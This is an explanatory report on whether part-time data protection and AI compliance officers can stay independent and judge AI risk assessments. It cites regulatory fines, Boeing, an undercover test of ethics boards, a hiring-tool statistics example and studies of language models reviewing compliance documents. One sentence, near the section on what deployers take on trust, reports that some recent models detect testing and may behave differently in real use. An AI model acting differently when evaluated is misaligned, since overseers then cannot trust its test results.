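Regulators had reached similar conclusions earlier. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined a telecoms company €50,000 because its DPO also headed compliance, risk management and audit, and so made decisions about personal data in those departments. In 2022 the Berlin authority fined a retail group's subsidiary €525,000. Its DPO was also managing director of two companies that processed data on its behalf, so he was supposed to monitor work that he managed.

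Self-review can also happen without breaking the X-FAB rule. If the benefits office chooses the software and asks the privacy manager, who is also the DPO, to draft the assessment, the manager has arguably decided neither why nor how the city will use the data. But when later asked as DPO whether the assessment is sound, the manager will be reviewing their own draft.

Under the GDPR, the DPO only advises on these assessments, but many organisations have the DPO write them. European regulators asked about this and other signs of weak independence in a joint survey, answered mostly by employers. The table gives the median of the national results.

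| What respondents reported about the DPO | Share |
|---|---|
| Drafts or carries out impact assessments | 33% |
| Takes part in decisions on processing personal data | 17% |
| Receives instructions on how to do the job | 14% |
| Is consulted on data protection issues all the time | 23% |
| Always has enough information to do the job | 42% |
| Sees the organisation follow their opinions "very well" | 54% |
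| Always has the reasons recorded when it rejects their advice | 35% |

The EDPB also found that about a fifth of respondents had made their DPO responsible for the lawfulness of the processing, which is the employer's duty. In seven countries, more than 20 per cent said the DPO belonged to the highest management. On average, 8 per cent of organisations said their DPO also had a management role, compared with 19 per cent of the DPOs who answered for themselves, though the two groups mostly came from different countries.

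An outside DPO can also have a conflict of interest. One regulator reported law firms that acted as a client's DPO and also represented that client in court in data protection cases. Another found one external DPO serving both an organisation and the supplier that processed its data. A consultant who was DPO for both the city and its housing software supplier would have to press the supplier for test results on the city's behalf and also advise the supplier on how to answer.

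### Orders and pressure

The median share of DPOs who receive instructions was 14 per cent, but the share was above 20 per cent in eight countries, and the highest was 35 per cent. Some of these instructions may have been harmless, such as a request to use a standard form. But most respondents were employers, who would have been admitting to something the law prohibits, so the true figure could well be higher.

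Reported punishment is rarer: between 0 and 4.35 per cent of respondents, depending on the country, said that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. This could mean that the legal ban on such punishment works, or that few DPOs object to anything their employer badly wants. An employer can also apply pressure without punishing anyone. Only 47 per cent of DPOs with a budget managed it themselves, and one regulator told the EDPB that the others might soften their criticism for fear of cuts.

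#### The Telenor case

The clearest recent penalty comes from Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU. In March 2025 its regulator fined the telecoms company Telenor 4 million kroner, about €334,000. According to GRC Report's *Telenor ASA Faces Sanctions for Deficiencies in Data Protection Officer Scheme*, the investigation started with anonymous tips and found no specific harm to anyone's privacy. Pearl Cohen's *Norway's Privacy Regulator Issues Fine for Organizational GDPR Breaches*, a law firm's summary, reports that the DPO had no access to senior management for more than a year, which made the officer a figurehead.

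The DPO also had a role in the company's legal work. WH Partners' *DPOs Can Wear Many Hats, But Not All* (2025) explains that Telenor never formally assessed whether the two roles conflicted. Telenor had no document excluding the DPO from decisions about data, so the DPO may have been reviewing decisions they had helped to make.

The regulator did not need to prove an actual conflict. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists the articles Telenor breached. They include the rules on supporting the DPO and on independence and direct reporting, but not Article 38(6), the rule on conflicts. An employer that gives its DPO a second job therefore takes a risk if it has not checked and recorded how the two roles fit together.

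Telenor ended its DPO arrangement after the regulator gave notice of its findings, according to MLex's *Telenor faces Norwegian GDPR fine over privacy compliance failures* (2025). The regulator ordered the company to assess whether the law requires it to have a DPO at all. If it does not, Telenor may be left without a DPO after being penalised because its previous one was powerless. The same could happen more easily with AI officers, because the EU's AI Act does not require them and some organisations will abolish a voluntary post if a regulator treats it strictly.

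Such fines are uncommon. Norway's digital ministry reports in *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026) that the regulator issued only two in 2025. One went to a municipality over tracking tools on a website, and the other to a large private company, presumably Telenor. In 132 other decisions, the regulator found a breach but imposed no sanction or corrective order. The ministry attributes this to a heavy caseload and the extra work that sanctions require.

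#### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Data protection officers can only advise, so their employers can ignore them. By contrast, some employees in American aviation have formal power over their employer's product. The Federal Aviation Administration lets large manufacturers select employees to check designs and aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays the employees it selects, and some also do ordinary engineering work for the company.

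Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee published its final report on the crashes in 2020. It had obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when the FAA was still certifying the aircraft. Among the certifying employees who replied, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a certifying engineer had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about the flight-control software later involved in both crashes. Colleagues did not investigate the concerns thoroughly, and the engineer did not report them to the FAA.

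The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing's arrangements still did not make these employees independent enough. Congress had already passed a law against interfering with them. An expert panel set up under that law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for interference. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate, especially through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

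Pressure continued after these reforms began. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, an employee outside the certification unit pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already judged that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

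These reviews describe an organisation far larger and more tightly regulated than a city, but a privacy manager would recognise the means of pressure. An employer that decides a person's pay, workload and job security can put pressure on them without threatening their oversight role. The power to withhold a signature gives colleagues a reason to apply pressure too. A delivery schedule at Boeing depended on that signature, whereas the benefits office can go ahead after hearing a DPO's advice.

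The 2016 survey may understate the company's influence on its certifiers. An engineer who complains of undue pressure can still tell the company's interest from the FAA's, and so has not been captured. Some of the other 61 per cent probably had managers who left them alone, but others may have cared about the schedule as much as their managers did, so nobody needed to press them.

### Reviewers who need customers

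Research ethics boards can veto studies, but in the United States some of them are businesses. A university's board reviews the university's own research, while independent commercial boards charge drug and device companies for reviews, much as accounting firms charge the companies they audit. A company that finds its board slow or difficult can take its next study elsewhere.

In 2008 and 2009 GAO, the congressional audit office, tested the system undercover, and Kutz (2009) described the operation to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. His team invented a medical device company and a researcher, with a forged medical licence and a mailbox as the business address. It also invented a product for women recovering from surgery, which closely resembled devices that the FDA classes as significant risks. The team sent three commercial boards a proposal to pour a litre of it into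 the patient's abdomen.

Two of the boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the proposal mentioned, which did not exist. The other asked for the diagram on which the researcher would record his incisions. A member of that board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The third, Coast IRB, approved it by seven votes to none. Its minutes called the product "probably very safe". The proposal claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device, and a search of the FDA's public database would have shown that it had not.

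*Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, shows how this happened. Coast's members normally voted within 48 hours of receiving a proposal, and Coast sent potential customers a coupon for a free review. The doctor assigned to examine the study questioned whether the FDA had approved the product, but nobody checked, and he told the other members that a lack of approval would not change his recommendation. The chair relied on him and voted without reading the full proposal.

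Coast's chief executive said a doctor on the board performed this kind of surgery himself and used a similar product. A reviewer with a relevant main job can recognise dangers that others miss, but may also too easily accept a proposal that looks familiar. The privacy manager could make the same mistake after several reviews of ordinary office software.

When the subcommittee asked Coast for documents about five months after the approval, Coast's staff realised within seconds that the device was not real, and within hours that the whole study was a sham. They already had enough training to catch it but had lacked a reason to check. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast later announced it would close.

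Kutz's team also showed that some companies wanted an easy reviewer. It set up a fake ethics board, with a three-legged dog called Trooper as president, and advertised fast approvals. A real company sent the board a study involving invasive surgery, and a research coordinator explained that the company had chosen it for its low price and quick turnaround. Five other companies made enquiries.

Members of Congress called it "IRB shopping" when researchers looked for a review board more likely to approve their study. In 2002 the government considered making researchers disclose earlier refusals to the next board they approached. It dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that IRB shopping either did not occur or was too small a problem to justify a rule. In-house AI review can create a similar opportunity. The White House memorandum accepts any uninvolved employee as a reviewer, so a project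 team can ask a colleague who has never caused it trouble, unless someone else assigns reviewers.

This test shows that seven people can hold a formal power of refusal without any of them looking for a reason to use it. It does not show how often commercial boards fail. Kutz's team picked boards with relatively light paperwork, which probably made approval more likely, and one failure out of three is statistically compatible with a true failure rate from about 1 to about 90 per cent.

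### What an approval rate shows

At the hearing, Representative Edward Markey presented figures from Coast's records. Over five years, its board had voted on 356 proposals and approved every one. Of 2,492 individual votes, one was against. The chief executive disputed the count, saying Coast had approved more studies than that and the figures might come from its internal audits. He said some of those audits had overturned earlier approvals.

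How damning the record is depends on how many of the proposals that reached the vote still deserved refusal. If 1 in 100 did, a careful board would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of approving all 356. If 1 in 1,000 did, the chance would have been about 70 per cent. A board can get close to the 1 in 1,000 rate by asking hard questions early, so that applicants improve weak proposals or withdraw them.

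In the undercover test, for example, Kutz's team withdrew its proposal from the two careful boards after their first comments. A member of one board said it had voted unanimously to reject the study, but the other could have had no refusal in its statistics, just an inactive file.

Suppose two cities each receive 20 proposals for AI systems in a year. In the first, the privacy manager asks for missing tests. Three offices drop their proposals, five change theirs, and the manager approves the remaining 17. In the second, the manager signs all 20 without reading them. Both managers approve every proposal that reaches a decision, so the difference shows only in the withdrawals and the changes to the files.

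| What to record | If the officer examines proposals | If the officer rubber-stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals withdrawn after the officer's questions | Some, with a traceable reason | Hardly any |
| Changes between the first and final versions | Tests, thresholds, uses, safeguards | Wording and missing form fields |
| Requests for missing evidence | Answered before approval | None, or still open at approval |
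| Time spent on each file | More for riskier systems | Similar for every file |
| A second reviewer's findings on the same files | Few serious faults missed | Serious faults missed regularly |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Before Coast approved the fictitious study, it asked for the consent form to be rewritten at a fifth-grade reading level, and the investigators did this with medical information from the internet. Counting revisions would have made this look like scrutiny. Someone has to compare the two versions to see whether the changes reduced a risk. Withdrawals can mislead too, since an office may drop a project for lack of money, or withdraw it and deploy the system without telling anyone.

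The second reviewer is the strongest check because it doesn't depend on the officer's account. Every year, an official from another city could review ten approved files without seeing the officer's comments and list the problems in each. Planting a flawed assessment, as Kutz's team did, is a more direct test, but it requires deception and works only until people expect it. The other records take almost no work to keep if the privacy manager saves the first version of each assessment, the questions and the final version. Few offices will do this unprompted, because the first version is more embarrassing than the final one.

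The same caution applies to the DPOs whose employers follow their opinions "very well". An employer may follow its DPO's advice because it respects that advice, or because the DPO has learned to recommend only what the employer already wants to do.

### Which protections help

An officer who wants to object can have several kinds of protection, from job security to the power to stop a deployment. No good comparisons exist of organisations with and without each protection, so weighing them has to rely on the cases above and on how each is supposed to work.

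The most familiar protection is the GDPR's ban on dismissing or penalising data protection officers (DPOs) for doing their job, and national law may go further. Mondaq's *ECJ Strengthens Position of Data Protection Officers* explains that German law allows removal only for a compelling reason. In X-FAB, the EU's Court of Justice accepted such rules as long as they do not undermine the GDPR's aims. Without that limit, strong job protection could keep a DPO with a conflict of interests in place.

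The ban does little to stop an employer from retaliating through a part-time officer's other job, much as Boeing's managers could retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. It would help if someone outside the benefits office's chain of command decided the manager's pay and appraisal in both jobs. The EDPB suggests setting out the DPO's duties and working conditions in an engagement letter and letting DPOs collect evidence of interference. These steps cost little, but they mainly help the officer win a dispute afterwards.

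Direct access to top management lets a privacy manager object before a decision is made. The EDPB found that one or two reports a year was the most common arrangement. On average, 17 per cent of respondents expected no reports to top management at all, and in four countries the share was 30 per cent or more. The city council can learn of a bad purchase from an annual report only after the city has made it. The privacy manager therefore needs the right to take a particular case to the council or the city's chief executive before anyone signs the contract. Even then, the purchase may go ahead, because the mayor may already have announced the software and the council may want it as much as the benefits office does.

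Requiring written reasons for overruling the officer puts the burden on the person who wants to go ahead. If the head of benefits must sign a statement explaining why the city will use the software without tests on translated documents, the head may prefer to ask the supplier for the tests. The statement also makes it harder to blame the privacy manager later. Yet only 35 per cent of respondents in the median country always recorded their reasons, and another 21 per cent didn't know or would not say. An employer that doesn't know probably has no fixed practice.

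The reasons officials give for accepting a risk can be very thin. In July 2025 the chief information officer of the US Social Security Administration approved copying a database of Social Security records to a cloud server. He wrote that the business need outweighed the security risk and that he accepted all the risks. The agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, made this public in a whistleblower complaint in August and resigned days later, saying that the agency had made it impossible to do his job legally and ethically. The agency maintained that the data were secure. This dispute was about a database, but an official could approve an AI system in the same words. The public would rarely hear of it, since neither the GDPR nor the White House memorandum requires an organisation to publish an officer's objections.

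A useful rule would require the reasons for overruling the officer to answer each objection, not just state that somebody accepts the risk. It would also cover the officer's early questions, because otherwise colleagues will try to persuade the officer not to put objections in writing, and there will be no objection on record to overrule.

The strongest protection is the power to stop a deployment, which makes the officer hard to ignore. But Coast had this power and did not use it, and Boeing's certifiers came under pressure because they had it. A DPO who approves some systems and blocks others also comes close to deciding how the organisation uses personal data, which the X-FAB test warns against. A part-time officer may be reluctant to delay a large project for weeks based on two days' reading.

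A temporary hold avoids some of these problems. An objection from the privacy manager could suspend the purchase for, say, ten working days. Only the city's chief executive could lift the hold early, by answering the objection in writing and sending a copy to the council. The decision would stay with someone who has the authority to make it, and the manager would have more time to make the case. Families may be waiting for housing during the hold, so emergencies would need an exception. Using holds too often would also lose the manager allies. But a hold takes little of the officer's time, and each use leaves a record that outsiders can check.

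None of this helps if the officer doesn't want to object. An employer can counter capture by reassigning the role every few years, but this gives up experience and the long appointments that the EDPS recommends. Exchanging files with another city avoids that trade-off. The second city's officer has no stake in the purchase, doesn't work with the benefits office and would need only a day or two a year to reread a sample of approved assessments.

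## Whether the officer can judge an AI risk assessment

Time and protection do little to help a privacy manager who can't spot the flaws in an AI risk assessment. These assessments mix administrative facts, which any careful reader can check, with claims about data and test results, which take some knowledge of statistics or machine learning to judge. Both are written in the same plain prose, so generalists may not notice which claims they aren't qualified to evaluate.

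### What a generalist can check, part by part

The contents of an AI risk assessment depend on the law. According to Langevin, US agencies' assessments of high-impact systems cover the purpose and expected benefit, data quality, the model's capability, effects on privacy and civil rights, and a cost analysis. They also include a reassessment schedule, the independent reviewer's findings and the signature of whoever accepts the risk. The table covers the parts that most assessments share, with the housing software in mind.

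| Part | What a careful generalist can check | What needs statistics or machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The stated use matches what the office plans to do | Whether what the model predicts is a fair stand-in for what the office wants to know |
| Affected people | The list includes everyone who could lose out, such as people who give up on an online form | Which groups are large enough to test separately |
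| Data | Where the data came from, what years and places they cover, and whether the law allows their use | Whether a harmless-looking field stands in for ethnicity or disability |
| Test results | There are results for each listed group and for the version on sale | Whether the measure suits the decision, and how far chance could have moved the figures |
| Safeguards | Caseworkers have the time and authority to override, and applicants can appeal | Whether the cases the software refers to a person are the ones it gets wrong |
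| Monitoring | Somebody must produce figures by a set date, and somebody must act on them | How large a change signals a real decline |
| Remaining risk | The text is plain about who could be harmed, and the right official accepts the risk | Whether the estimate of harm follows from the tests |

If a risk assessment gets the AI's purpose wrong, the rest of it can be invalid. Suppose the supplier tested the software for sorting applications into a queue, but the benefits office plans to use the score to refuse people. Then the supplier's error rates don't apply to the office's use. The privacy manager can catch this by comparing the supplier's instructions with the office's procedures. Catching a subtler version of the mistake takes a specialist. If the supplier trained the model on caseworkers' past decisions, the model predicts whom caseworkers would have refused rather than who is ineligible,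 and it will repeat their mistakes about eligible people.

Generalists are most likely to misread the test results, because these look simple. An accuracy of 94 per cent sounds good, but software that approved everybody would reach it if 94 in 100 applicants were eligible. Other errors can't be seen in the text of the assessment. If some of the test applications were also in the training data, the model was trained on the answers and will do worse in real use than in the test. A reader can find this out only by asking how the supplier kept the two sets apart, so one who doesn't know to ask will miss it.

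Safeguards also depend on the tests. Many systems send doubtful cases to a person, but the software determines which cases are doubtful. If it misreads a badly scanned translation with complete confidence, no caseworker will look at that file. The city's leaders, not statisticians, should decide how many wrongful refusals to accept in exchange for faster decisions, but they first need a reliable estimate of how many there would be.

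### A hiring tool that only just passes

Suppose the city also wants a tool that shortlists job applicants. The supplier's assessment reports a trial with 500 men and 50 women. The tool selected 150 of the men (30 per cent) and 12 of the women (24 per cent), so the women's selection rate was 0.80 times the men's.

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is a warning sign of discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. New York City's bias audit law requires employers to publish ratios of this kind for hiring tools. A tool with a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes. An officer working through a form will find the test, the result and the threshold, and will tick the box.

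If the tool had selected one woman fewer, the ratio would have been 0.73 and the tool would have failed. With one more, the ratio would have been 0.87. A result that depends so heavily on one applicant can't be very informative, and a 95 per cent confidence interval shows how uninformative it is. Roughly, this is the range of true ratios that the trial results are compatible with. The usual method works on the logarithm of the ratio, because on that scale halving and doubling are equally far from no difference:

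1. Work out the uncertainty from the women: 1/12 − 1/50 = 0.0633.
2. Do the same for the men: 1/150 − 1/500 = 0.0047.
3. Add the two (0.068) and take the square root, which gives 0.26.
4. Multiply by 1.96, the standard factor for a 95 per cent interval, which gives 0.51.
5. Convert back from logarithms: e to the power of 0.51 is 1.67.
6. Divide 0.80 by 1.67 for the lower end, and multiply it by 1.67 for the upper end.

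The interval runs from 0.48 to 1.33, so the tool may select women at about half the rate of men or at a rate a third higher. The trial therefore does not show whether the tool puts women at a serious disadvantage or at none. A tool that selected women and men at the same rate would select 12 or fewer of 50 women in about 22 per cent of trials, and one that selected women at half the men's rate would select 12 or more in about 6 per cent.

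Adding more men to the trial would barely narrow the interval, because 93 per cent of the uncertainty comes from the women's selection rate. With 5,000 men and the same 50 women, the interval would be 0.49 to 1.31. With 500 men, the trial would need about 380 women before the interval around a ratio of 0.80 excluded equal selection rates. With 5,000 men, 500 women and the same selection rates, the interval would be 0.68 to 0.94. The tool would still pass the four-fifths rule, but there would be good evidence that it selects women less often.

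An expert would therefore ask for more data before the city relied on the tool. The supplier may have results from other customers, or the city could run the tool on several years of past applicants. The expert would also ask whether the selection rate is the right measure. Suppose recruiters who never saw the tool's choices judged 200 of the men and 15 of the women suitable, including everyone the tool selected. The tool then found 75 per cent of the suitable men and 80 per cent of the suitable women. By this measure, which specialists call equal opportunity, women did slightly better. This result can be trusted only if the recruiters judged women fairly, and the city's personnel manager may know more about that than the expert does.

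The officer can be suspicious of a result based on 12 people without knowing the formula. A privacy manager could learn in an afternoon to ask how many people were in the smallest group, and asking that would have stopped this approval. It is harder to prepare generalists for flaws that nobody has described to them.

### What the deployer has to take on trust

Even specialists would struggle with some assessments because the deployer sees only part of the evidence. Under the AI Act, the provider must give deployers instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The fuller technical documentation is for the authorities, and the provider need not give it to deployers. The city will not normally receive the training data or the test cases, so it cannot repeat the provider's tests. If the provider updates the model, its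 earlier test results may no longer apply.

Officers have few real documents to learn from. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) wanted to test how well language models judge AI Act documentation, but they found little or none from real systems in public, so they had a model write it. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) used public code repositories, starting with 128, because companies often keep high-risk systems proprietary. It excluded one candidate, a system that scored people for welfare fraud, because journalists, not the provider, had written its documentation.

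Assessments that governments publish can lack detail. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed Canadian algorithmic impact assessment of a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. The assessment began with yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, with no room to elaborate, and it gave no detail on the tool's training or design. A privacy manager could check every answer on such a form and learn almost nothing about why the tool might fail. The U.S. Labor Department has an assessment form that assigns each use a risk category, but Langevin notes that the completed assessments do not appear to be public.

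Careful documents can also omit problems that a test of the system would reveal. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) compared a manual expert audit of two systems, a chatbot and a generator of marketing texts, with their existing documents. The auditors found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the generator, none of which were flagged in the documents. The generator's model card, a standard summary of a model, correctly described it as producing new content, but the outputs lacked the machine-readable mark that the AI Act requires. The generator's descriptions of beauty products also varied with the demographic group, and nobody had tested for bias. The audit covered only two systems, and a model card is not meant to list violations, but an officer who read only the documents would have had no reason to object.

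Some recent models detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use, which makes test results harder to interpret, even for specialists.

A city can reduce this dependence by testing the software on its own cases. It could take 100 old applications from eligible people with translated documents, have experienced caseworkers confirm the right decisions, and run the files through the software. If the software wrongly refused nine, the true rate of wrongful refusals would be between about 4 and 16 per cent, clearly worse than the overall rate of 3 per cent. At fifteen files a day, the checking would take one caseworker about seven days. Cities rarely have enough files to detect the small improvements an officer might make, but they may well have enough to detect a gap this large. The city needs the supplier's permission to run the test, so it should ask before signing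 the contract.

### How much reviewers know about AI

The most direct evidence comes from research ethics committees, which now review many studies that use AI. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (Haule, Mloka and Aboud, 2026) reports interviews from 2023 and 2024 with 15 members and 10 secretariat staff of ten Tanzanian health research ethics committees. Only one of the 15 members was an information technologist. The head of one secretariat said staff could make sure forms were complete, but that "assessing algorithmic fairness or bias is beyond our current capacity". Another said the committee had no systems for validating AI datasets or monitoring what algorithms produced. Half of the secretariat staff had more than five years' experience, and interviewees thought the lack of AI expertise mattered more than any lack of general experience.

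Tanzanian committees are also short of money and staff, so their difficulties may be worse than those of a well-funded university. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, another interview study, covers several countries. Some of the researchers interviewed found ethics committees too cautious and struggled to explain their models to them. The interviewees said this created paperwork without making anyone safer. Reviewers who can't judge a system may approve a bad one or delay a good one, and neither mistake will be obvious to them.

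*Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use*, published in 2021, reports interviews with researchers who used AI on health data. The researchers said their ethics committees asked mostly about privacy and anonymity, and only two mentioned requests for information about the AI software. This suggests that the committees focused on the risk they already knew how to assess. A privacy manager who reads the housing assessment will be tempted to do the same, because their best objections will be about personal data.

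For privacy staff, most of the evidence concerns what employers look for. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, analysed 1,143 American privacy job advertisements from the summer of 2025. Artificial intelligence appeared in 51 per cent of the advertisements, and 68 job titles included "AI". Communication skills had 1,030 mentions, but only 96 advertisements mentioned Python, a programming language widely used in data analysis, and only 66 mentioned SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A certificate in AI governance appeared 16 times, compared with 373 for the most common privacy certificate.

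Some of those references to AI may describe the employer's business rather than the job, and employers don't always hire the person they advertise for. An officer can also judge a table of results without writing code. Even so, many employers seem to be adding AI to privacy jobs without asking for the skills to examine it. ITPro's *Data privacy professionals are severely underfunded* reports a survey by ISACA, a professional association, in which 63 per cent of respondents named experience with different technologies as a skills gap in privacy teams. Petrosyan and Akinwumi point out in *From Policy to Practice* (2024) that the US government's 2024 rules for chief AI officers listed no specific qualifications.

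#### Technical staff make mistakes too

An organisation could give the role to somebody technical. That would help with some questions, but companies that develop AI have also had trouble with a lack of expertise. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on fairness, safety and similar matters. More than 120 of the studies found that even people whose job includes this work often lack the expertise for it.

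Some of the mistakes would matter in the hiring example. In several studies, practitioners who wanted to use fairness software did not understand the difference between comparing selection rates and comparing what share of each group's suitable applicants the tool finds. Others ran every fairness measure the software offered, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. Some tried to remove bias by deleting the applicant's sex from the data, which does not work if other fields, such as a career break, reveal it. In a 2020 study, data scientists put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour by the model.

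Most of this evidence comes from interviews. Deng and colleagues count 106 studies that used interviews and only two controlled experiments, so their review cannot show how often a trained reviewer misses a serious flaw. They also report progress, as practitioners have begun to use fairness software regularly since 2023. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that any engineer can judge a risk assessment. The city's IT manager may know how to connect the hiring tool to the personnel system and still accept the ratio of 0.80.

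### What the generalist knows

Supporters of the part-time officer can reply that the worst mistakes are often not statistical, and that an insider is better placed to see them. The privacy manager may know that applicants with translated documents often rely on a charity to fill in the form, so one volunteer's habits affect hundreds of files. The supplier could not learn this through machine learning, and without knowing it, nobody would think to test those files separately.

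Deng and colleagues report that AI developers increasingly bring in outside experts, such as clinicians for medical systems, to find problems their own staff would miss. Langevin argues that agencies need procurement, privacy and subject specialists who can fit the technology into real decisions, as well as people who understand models.

Local knowledge helps the officer ask good questions, but it does not always let them judge the answers. If the privacy manager asks about translated documents and the supplier replies that the model is "robust across document types", the manager needs to recognize that this is not a test result. Deng and colleagues report that people with backgrounds in ethics, law and design often have trouble here because they struggle to turn a principle into something engineers can carry out. The manager would do better to ask how many eligible applicants with translated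 documents were in the test and how many of them the software refused. Asking this takes little technical skill, and a supplier that cannot answer has probably not run the test.

### Borrowing specialists

Ethics boards have long filled gaps in expertise by bringing in specialists. US rules let a board invite outside specialists to advise on a study but not to vote. *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise* describes boards that call on consultants as needed, and others that draw reviewers from a very large membership to suit each study. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* suggests that universities recruit their own computer scientists to join reviews case by case. Emory University has an internal specialist, Chuan Huang, who gave a talk in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026). Like a part-time compliance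 officer, he has another main job, as an imaging scientist, but he has reviewed studies for Emory's board since 2016 and describes himself as an AI expert reviewer.

Governments can do this less formally. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) draws on interviews with officials at six German agencies. Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had their own unit or officer, often in a separate part of the organisation. Arrangements that worked better included teams of experts from several departments that helped manage projects, and informal networks of AI specialists from different units. Six interviews aren't enough to show that these arrangements cause projects to succeed, but the city could copy them at little cost.

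A shared specialist would not have to work full time either. If twelve towns each bought two high-risk systems a year, and each purchase needed two days of the specialist's time, the work would take 48 days a year, or about one day a week. The specialist would review only the test results and the monitoring plan. Each town's own officer would still check the system's purpose, whom it affects and the office's procedures.

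The difficulty is that a generalist has to know when to call. Tanzanian committees also found that arranging outside reviewers added to their workload, and that files piled up when none was available. A short list of triggers would help with both problems. The officer would send the assessment to the specialist if:

- the smallest group in the tests has fewer than a few hundred people;
- the only result is an overall accuracy figure;
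- the supplier does not explain how it chose the test cases;
- the office wants to use the system for something the supplier did not test.

The hiring tool would set off the first trigger. A fixed list will miss unusual flaws, but the officer can check it in minutes instead of guessing at the limits of their own knowledge. The specialists need scrutiny too, since people who understand hiring software have often worked for the companies that sell it.

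### Letting AI read the documents

Language models are now the cheapest source of technical help, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do this work. Marino and colleagues had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring. They steered about a third of the excerpts towards compliance with an article of the AI Act and the rest towards a breach. Six people with legal training rated the excerpts, three to each, from 1 (very probably breaks the article) to 5 (very probably complies). Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's score with the experts' median.

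The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all but 7 of the 120 excerpts within one point of the three lawyers' median. Its agreement with them was 0.863, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The lawyers agreed less with one another, at 0.651 on a related scale, and gave one excerpt about credit scoring a 1, a 5 and a 5. The two agreement figures aren't directly comparable, because the median of three people's scores is steadier than any one person's. Still, a good model's reading seems to have been about as close to the lawyers' view as another lawyer's would have been.

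Several models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54 per cent of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 2 per cent below it. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency but made its scores worse in other respects. An officer under pressure to approve might prefer a lenient model.

These were the leading models of 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but better models will not remove the limits of the study's design. A model wrote the documents with breaches built in, so the breaches may be easier to find than those in a real supplier's file. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could tailor their documentation to the models that check it. The experts judged only the text, so if a supplier claimed to have tested 5,000 women but had tested 50, neither the model nor the lawyers would have noticed.

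#### Asking an assistant about the law

Officers may also use AI to find out what the rules require. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked eight assistants 110 questions about the AI Act. Five were products or prototypes built for regulatory or similar work, and three were general systems with web search or a simple document search. A language model marked the answers against expert-written checklists, and a human reviewer who checked a sample of 50 marks agreed with all of them.

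The four best assistants got 89 or 90 per cent of the questions completely right. Two of these were general systems, so an officer with an ordinary subscription might do as well as one whose city bought a specialised product. The weakest specialised assistant got 63 per cent. In a harder version, a simulated user said the answer might contain errors and asked the assistant to think again. Most scores barely changed, and some improved.

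One of the questions that assistants most often got wrong asked what a deployer must do when it has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk. In 30 of 48 markings, the answer left out what kind of risk triggers the duty. The test used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the amendment that postponed the deployer's duties, so a high score does not show that an assistant knows the current dates. Virgolin and colleagues work for the company that ran the contest or for a related one, but they have published the questions and the code.

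Simpler tools do worse. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 free online checkers, most of them questionnaires. Ten covered the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain most of what an officer needs to examine: risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for deployers, human oversight and accuracy. One chatbot changed a wrong classification after the user objected, but a head of benefits who disliked a correct classification could object too. Tao and colleagues warn that such tools can create a false sense of compliance.

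Ethics boards have the same trouble with off-the-shelf products. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites a preliminary review of 42 AI applications for ethics-board work, which found that developers had trained only four specifically for that purpose, one of them on a single consent form.

#### Where AI help would matter most

These experiments tested knowledge of the law and agreement with lawyers, but the hiring tool's assessment needs a reader who notices that 12 women are too few. A current model can calculate the interval from 0.48 to 1.33 in seconds if the assessment gives the four counts and somebody asks whether they are enough. It can also list the tests that such a document should include but doesn't. This narrows the gap between the generalist and the statistician, though the officer still has to get the missing figures from the supplier.

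AI can also produce more than an officer can use. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* describes a tool that reads a system's documents and lists the requirements it must meet under the Act. The tool produced 126 requirements for one system and 124 for another, more than the six experts who checked its work could rate. A privacy manager who spends one day a week on the role, or 340 hours a year, needs about 124 of those hours for training and routine work. With 12 systems, that leaves about 18 hours for each, or less than nine minutes per requirement if all of them applied, though some would not fall to a deployer.

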